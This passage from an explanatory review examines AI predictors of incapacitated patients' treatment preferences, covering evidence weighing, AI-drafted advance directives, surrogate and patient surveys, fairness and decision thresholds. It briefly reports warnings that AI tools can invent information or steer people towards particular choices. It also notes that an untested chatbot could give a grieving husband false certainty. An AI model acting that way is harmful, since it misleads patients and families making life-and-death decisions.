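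The dilemma works well when the records contain a clear statement or nothing useful at all, but many records fall between these extremes. Suppose 80% of similar patients want a treatment, and one patient's messages contain five remarks about hating to depend on others. None mentions life support, and each is only twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse. Any one of them lowers the probability that he wants treatment from 80% to 67%. If they are independent, all five together lower it much further:

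odds of wanting treatment = 80/20 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.125, or a probability of about 11%

If the remarks overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the probability is 50%. The hard part is deciding how much evidence the remarks provide together. A well-tested predictive model might do this better than a family reading a retriever's results.

The model needs other people's data to weigh each remark, so Marchegiani could rightly object that its answer doesn't rest only on this patient's values. But relatives also interpret remarks using what they know about people, and the retriever would have to rely on similar knowledge. Marchegiani's sample output presents Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, although Alice never said that one implied the other.

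The dilemma is also less convincing for situations the patient never considered. When a P4 is built from a patient's answers about imagined treatments, Marchegiani would have doctors read those answers themselves, or have the patient use the time to write an advance directive instead. But P4-DT predicted choices in scenarios it had not learned from, for which there were no recorded answers to read.

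Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy is an empirical question and wants researchers to compare the P4 with a retriever as well as with surrogates. Researchers could randomly give surrogates the retrieved statements, a prediction or both, and see which group best predicts the patient's answers. Surrogates made little use of P4-DT's predictions, and they might be more willing to trust statements they could recognise and check.

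### Recording a choice in advance

Funer and Hempeler argue that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes as into predicting them, so that fewer patients need a prediction. They rank a recorded choice above a predicted one because it is better evidence, since the patient actually formed and expressed the preference, and because it is an act of self-determination. They cite the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that signing an advance directive is making a decision, not just providing evidence of what one would decide. If S had signed a directive refusing artificial feeding, her doctors would have her decision, whereas a 90% prediction would give them only evidence.

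Decades of encouraging people to write advance directives have had limited success. Earp and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found no evidence that advance care planning influenced end-of-life decisions or made treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Many people never write a directive, and those who do can't foresee every situation. Sharadin would use much stronger incentives, such as making a directive a condition of publicly subsidised non-emergency care. More people would then complete one, but those who do so to get treatment may not think hard about their answers.

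Digital tools could help people think through their preferences, as well as help doctors find the form that records them. Funer and Hempeler describe websites that explore a person's values, an app that simulates future quality of life, and systems that remind doctors to start a conversation about preferences. They also warn that AI tools can invent information or steer people towards particular choices.

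Several commentators have suggested using a P4 to draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve while they still can. This is probably the best use of a personal predictor, because the person can catch its mistakes and makes their own choice by approving the final version. Sim and colleagues similarly suggest that AI agents could act as personal advocates, with person and agent becoming more intelligible to each other over time.

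People may approve whatever the draft contains. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which the default options in advance directives influenced the goals patients set. If a model has little information about Susan, its draft will contain the common answer. If she is tired and signs it, the population norm becomes her documented wish, and no later reader could tell that it began as a guess. It would be safer to ask Susan for her answer and her reasons first, then show her the prediction and discuss any difference. The record should keep her original answer too.

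### Relevance in intensive care

*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that these tools have not been adopted because they ignore the circumstances of the decision. It coins the term "substitutive design fallacy" for the mistake of building predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, which more personal data would not fix.

On the first day after a severe brain injury, doctors may need to know whether a patient would accept an operation with a very uncertain outcome. Two weeks later, they may have a clearer prognosis and need to know whether she would accept living with a particular disability. A general prediction that she would not want life support is little help with either decision. A useful tool would have to predict her preference for each specific decision and update that prediction as the prognosis changed.

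Designing a tool for a particular decision makes it easier to use and test, but its predictions can still reflect what most people want, so developers need to check whether they reflect the individual patient's preferences. Design is also unlikely to be the only reason hospitals have not adopted these tools. The first machine-learning patient preference predictor appeared only in 2025, and no one has tested a predictor on as many real patients as a hospital would reasonably want.

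Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which German anaesthetists and internists were generally hesitant about AI that predicts patients' preferences. The doctors worried that they could not explain its answers and that patients would lose their individuality, but they also thought it might save time and increase objectivity.

### What surrogates and patients want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one would support using a PPP if it made surrogates more accurate, 10 strongly and 11 moderately. Some valued it as a starting point or as a reminder to decide as the patient would. One woman, married for over 60 years, thought it might reassure surrogates that they were not alone. That would be a serious benefit, because in one intensive care study they cite, a third of relatives who made decisions developed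 symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

The article is inconsistent about why the other five were opposed. Its abstract reports that all five based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but its results give that reason for only two and mention other worries, including discrimination. A sample of 26 volunteers from a few American cities can show what surrogates might think, but not how common each view is. The volunteers also judged a hypothetical tool, assuming it worked.

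Of the 26 participants, 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use a predictor. This conflicts with the research on patients that Howard and colleagues cite, in which most patients put accuracy ahead of sparing their families. Suppose Susan wants her doctors to use a predictor and her daughter refuses. If the point of substituted judgment is to respect Susan's wishes, her wish about the method should usually count too. Howard and colleagues leave the question open but suggest that patients discuss it with their surrogate in advance and consider choosing another if they can't agree.

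Some surrogates saw no need for a predictor because they already knew what the patient wanted. These surrogates may benefit most from one, since confidence is only a weak sign of accuracy. But an accurate prediction could also take away a certainty that protects them from distress.

Five participants feared that hospitals would use a PPP to deny expensive care. This fear is reasonable, because a hospital can save money when a PPP predicts that a patient would refuse treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such orders could accurately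 predict who has one, yet wrongly infer that patients who distrust doctors want every treatment.

In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 people with serious heart conditions in six European countries about implanted defibrillators, which can restore a normal heartbeat with a shock. Respondents generally thought AI could support the decision to implant one, but their support for delegating that decision to AI averaged only 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 5.

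Support for delegating it to "personalised risk prediction" models averaged 3.13, just above the middle of the scale, even though such models can use AI. A tool's name could therefore affect whether patients accept it. A hospital that called its preference predictor a "personal values model" might get more consent without giving patients a better reason to agree.

These results apply only indirectly to preference prediction. The tools in the survey predict heart risk, and the respondents were able to take part in the decision and strongly wanted to. They volunteered online and were unusually well educated. Someone who rejects delegation while awake might still prefer an AI prediction to a stranger's guess if they were unconscious and had no family. Funer and Hempeler cite a proposal to give an algorithm decision-making authority, ahead of relatives, when no one has legal authority to decide.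 Neither study asked about that case.

### How sure do doctors need to be?

Critics and defenders of the P4 also disagree about how accurate it must be. In 2024, Earp and colleagues wrote that it needed to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Their 2026 reply quotes Biller-Andorno and co-authors, who object that a tool used to question surrogates or settle their disputes should demonstrably outperform them. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 no more accurate than surrogates could still be faster, ease the burden on relatives and help patients who have no surrogate. Both sides can be right because they are describing different uses. S's family, for example, would need much stronger evidence to use a P4 to settle their dispute than to use it to start a conversation.

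Average accuracy doesn't settle what to do for one patient, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let p be the probability that S wants the feeding, W the harm of withdrawing it if she wants it, and C the harm of continuing it if she doesn't. Stopping has the lower expected harm when

p × W < (1 − p) × C, or p < C / (W + C)

If wrongly stopping treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, doctors should stop only when the chance that the patient would want treatment is below 25%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The 85% figure for refusal implies a 15% chance that the patient would want treatment, which would justify stopping in the first case and continuing in the second. A more accurate predictor can improve the estimate of that chance, but it cannot determine how bad each mistake is.

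That also depends partly on S's values. Some people would consider years in a vegetative state worse than an early death, and for them the ratio could be reversed. People could state in an advance directive which mistake they would rather others made. Where nobody knows, one reason to wait is that doctors can stop the feeding later but cannot reverse a death. A short delay also gives the family time to look for better evidence, though it prolongs treatment she may not have wanted.

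### Where deployment stands

In October 2025, *Patient preference predictors revisited* reported that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. Ahmad's project in Seattle was then at an early stage. P4-DT has since been tested in a small study with patients and surrogates, but the study did not guide anyone's treatment.

Other kinds of AI are entering the care of seriously ill people. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), an American webinar series held in October, describes tools that talk with patients, assist during appointments or identify patients who could benefit from palliative care. Its description doesn't mention preference prediction, but this is only weak evidence that preference predictors haven't been adopted.

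However, families don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt these systems. S's husband could paste her messages into an ordinary chatbot and ask what she would have wanted. He would get a fluent answer from a system that nobody had tested for this purpose, and her doctors might never learn that a chatbot had made him certain.
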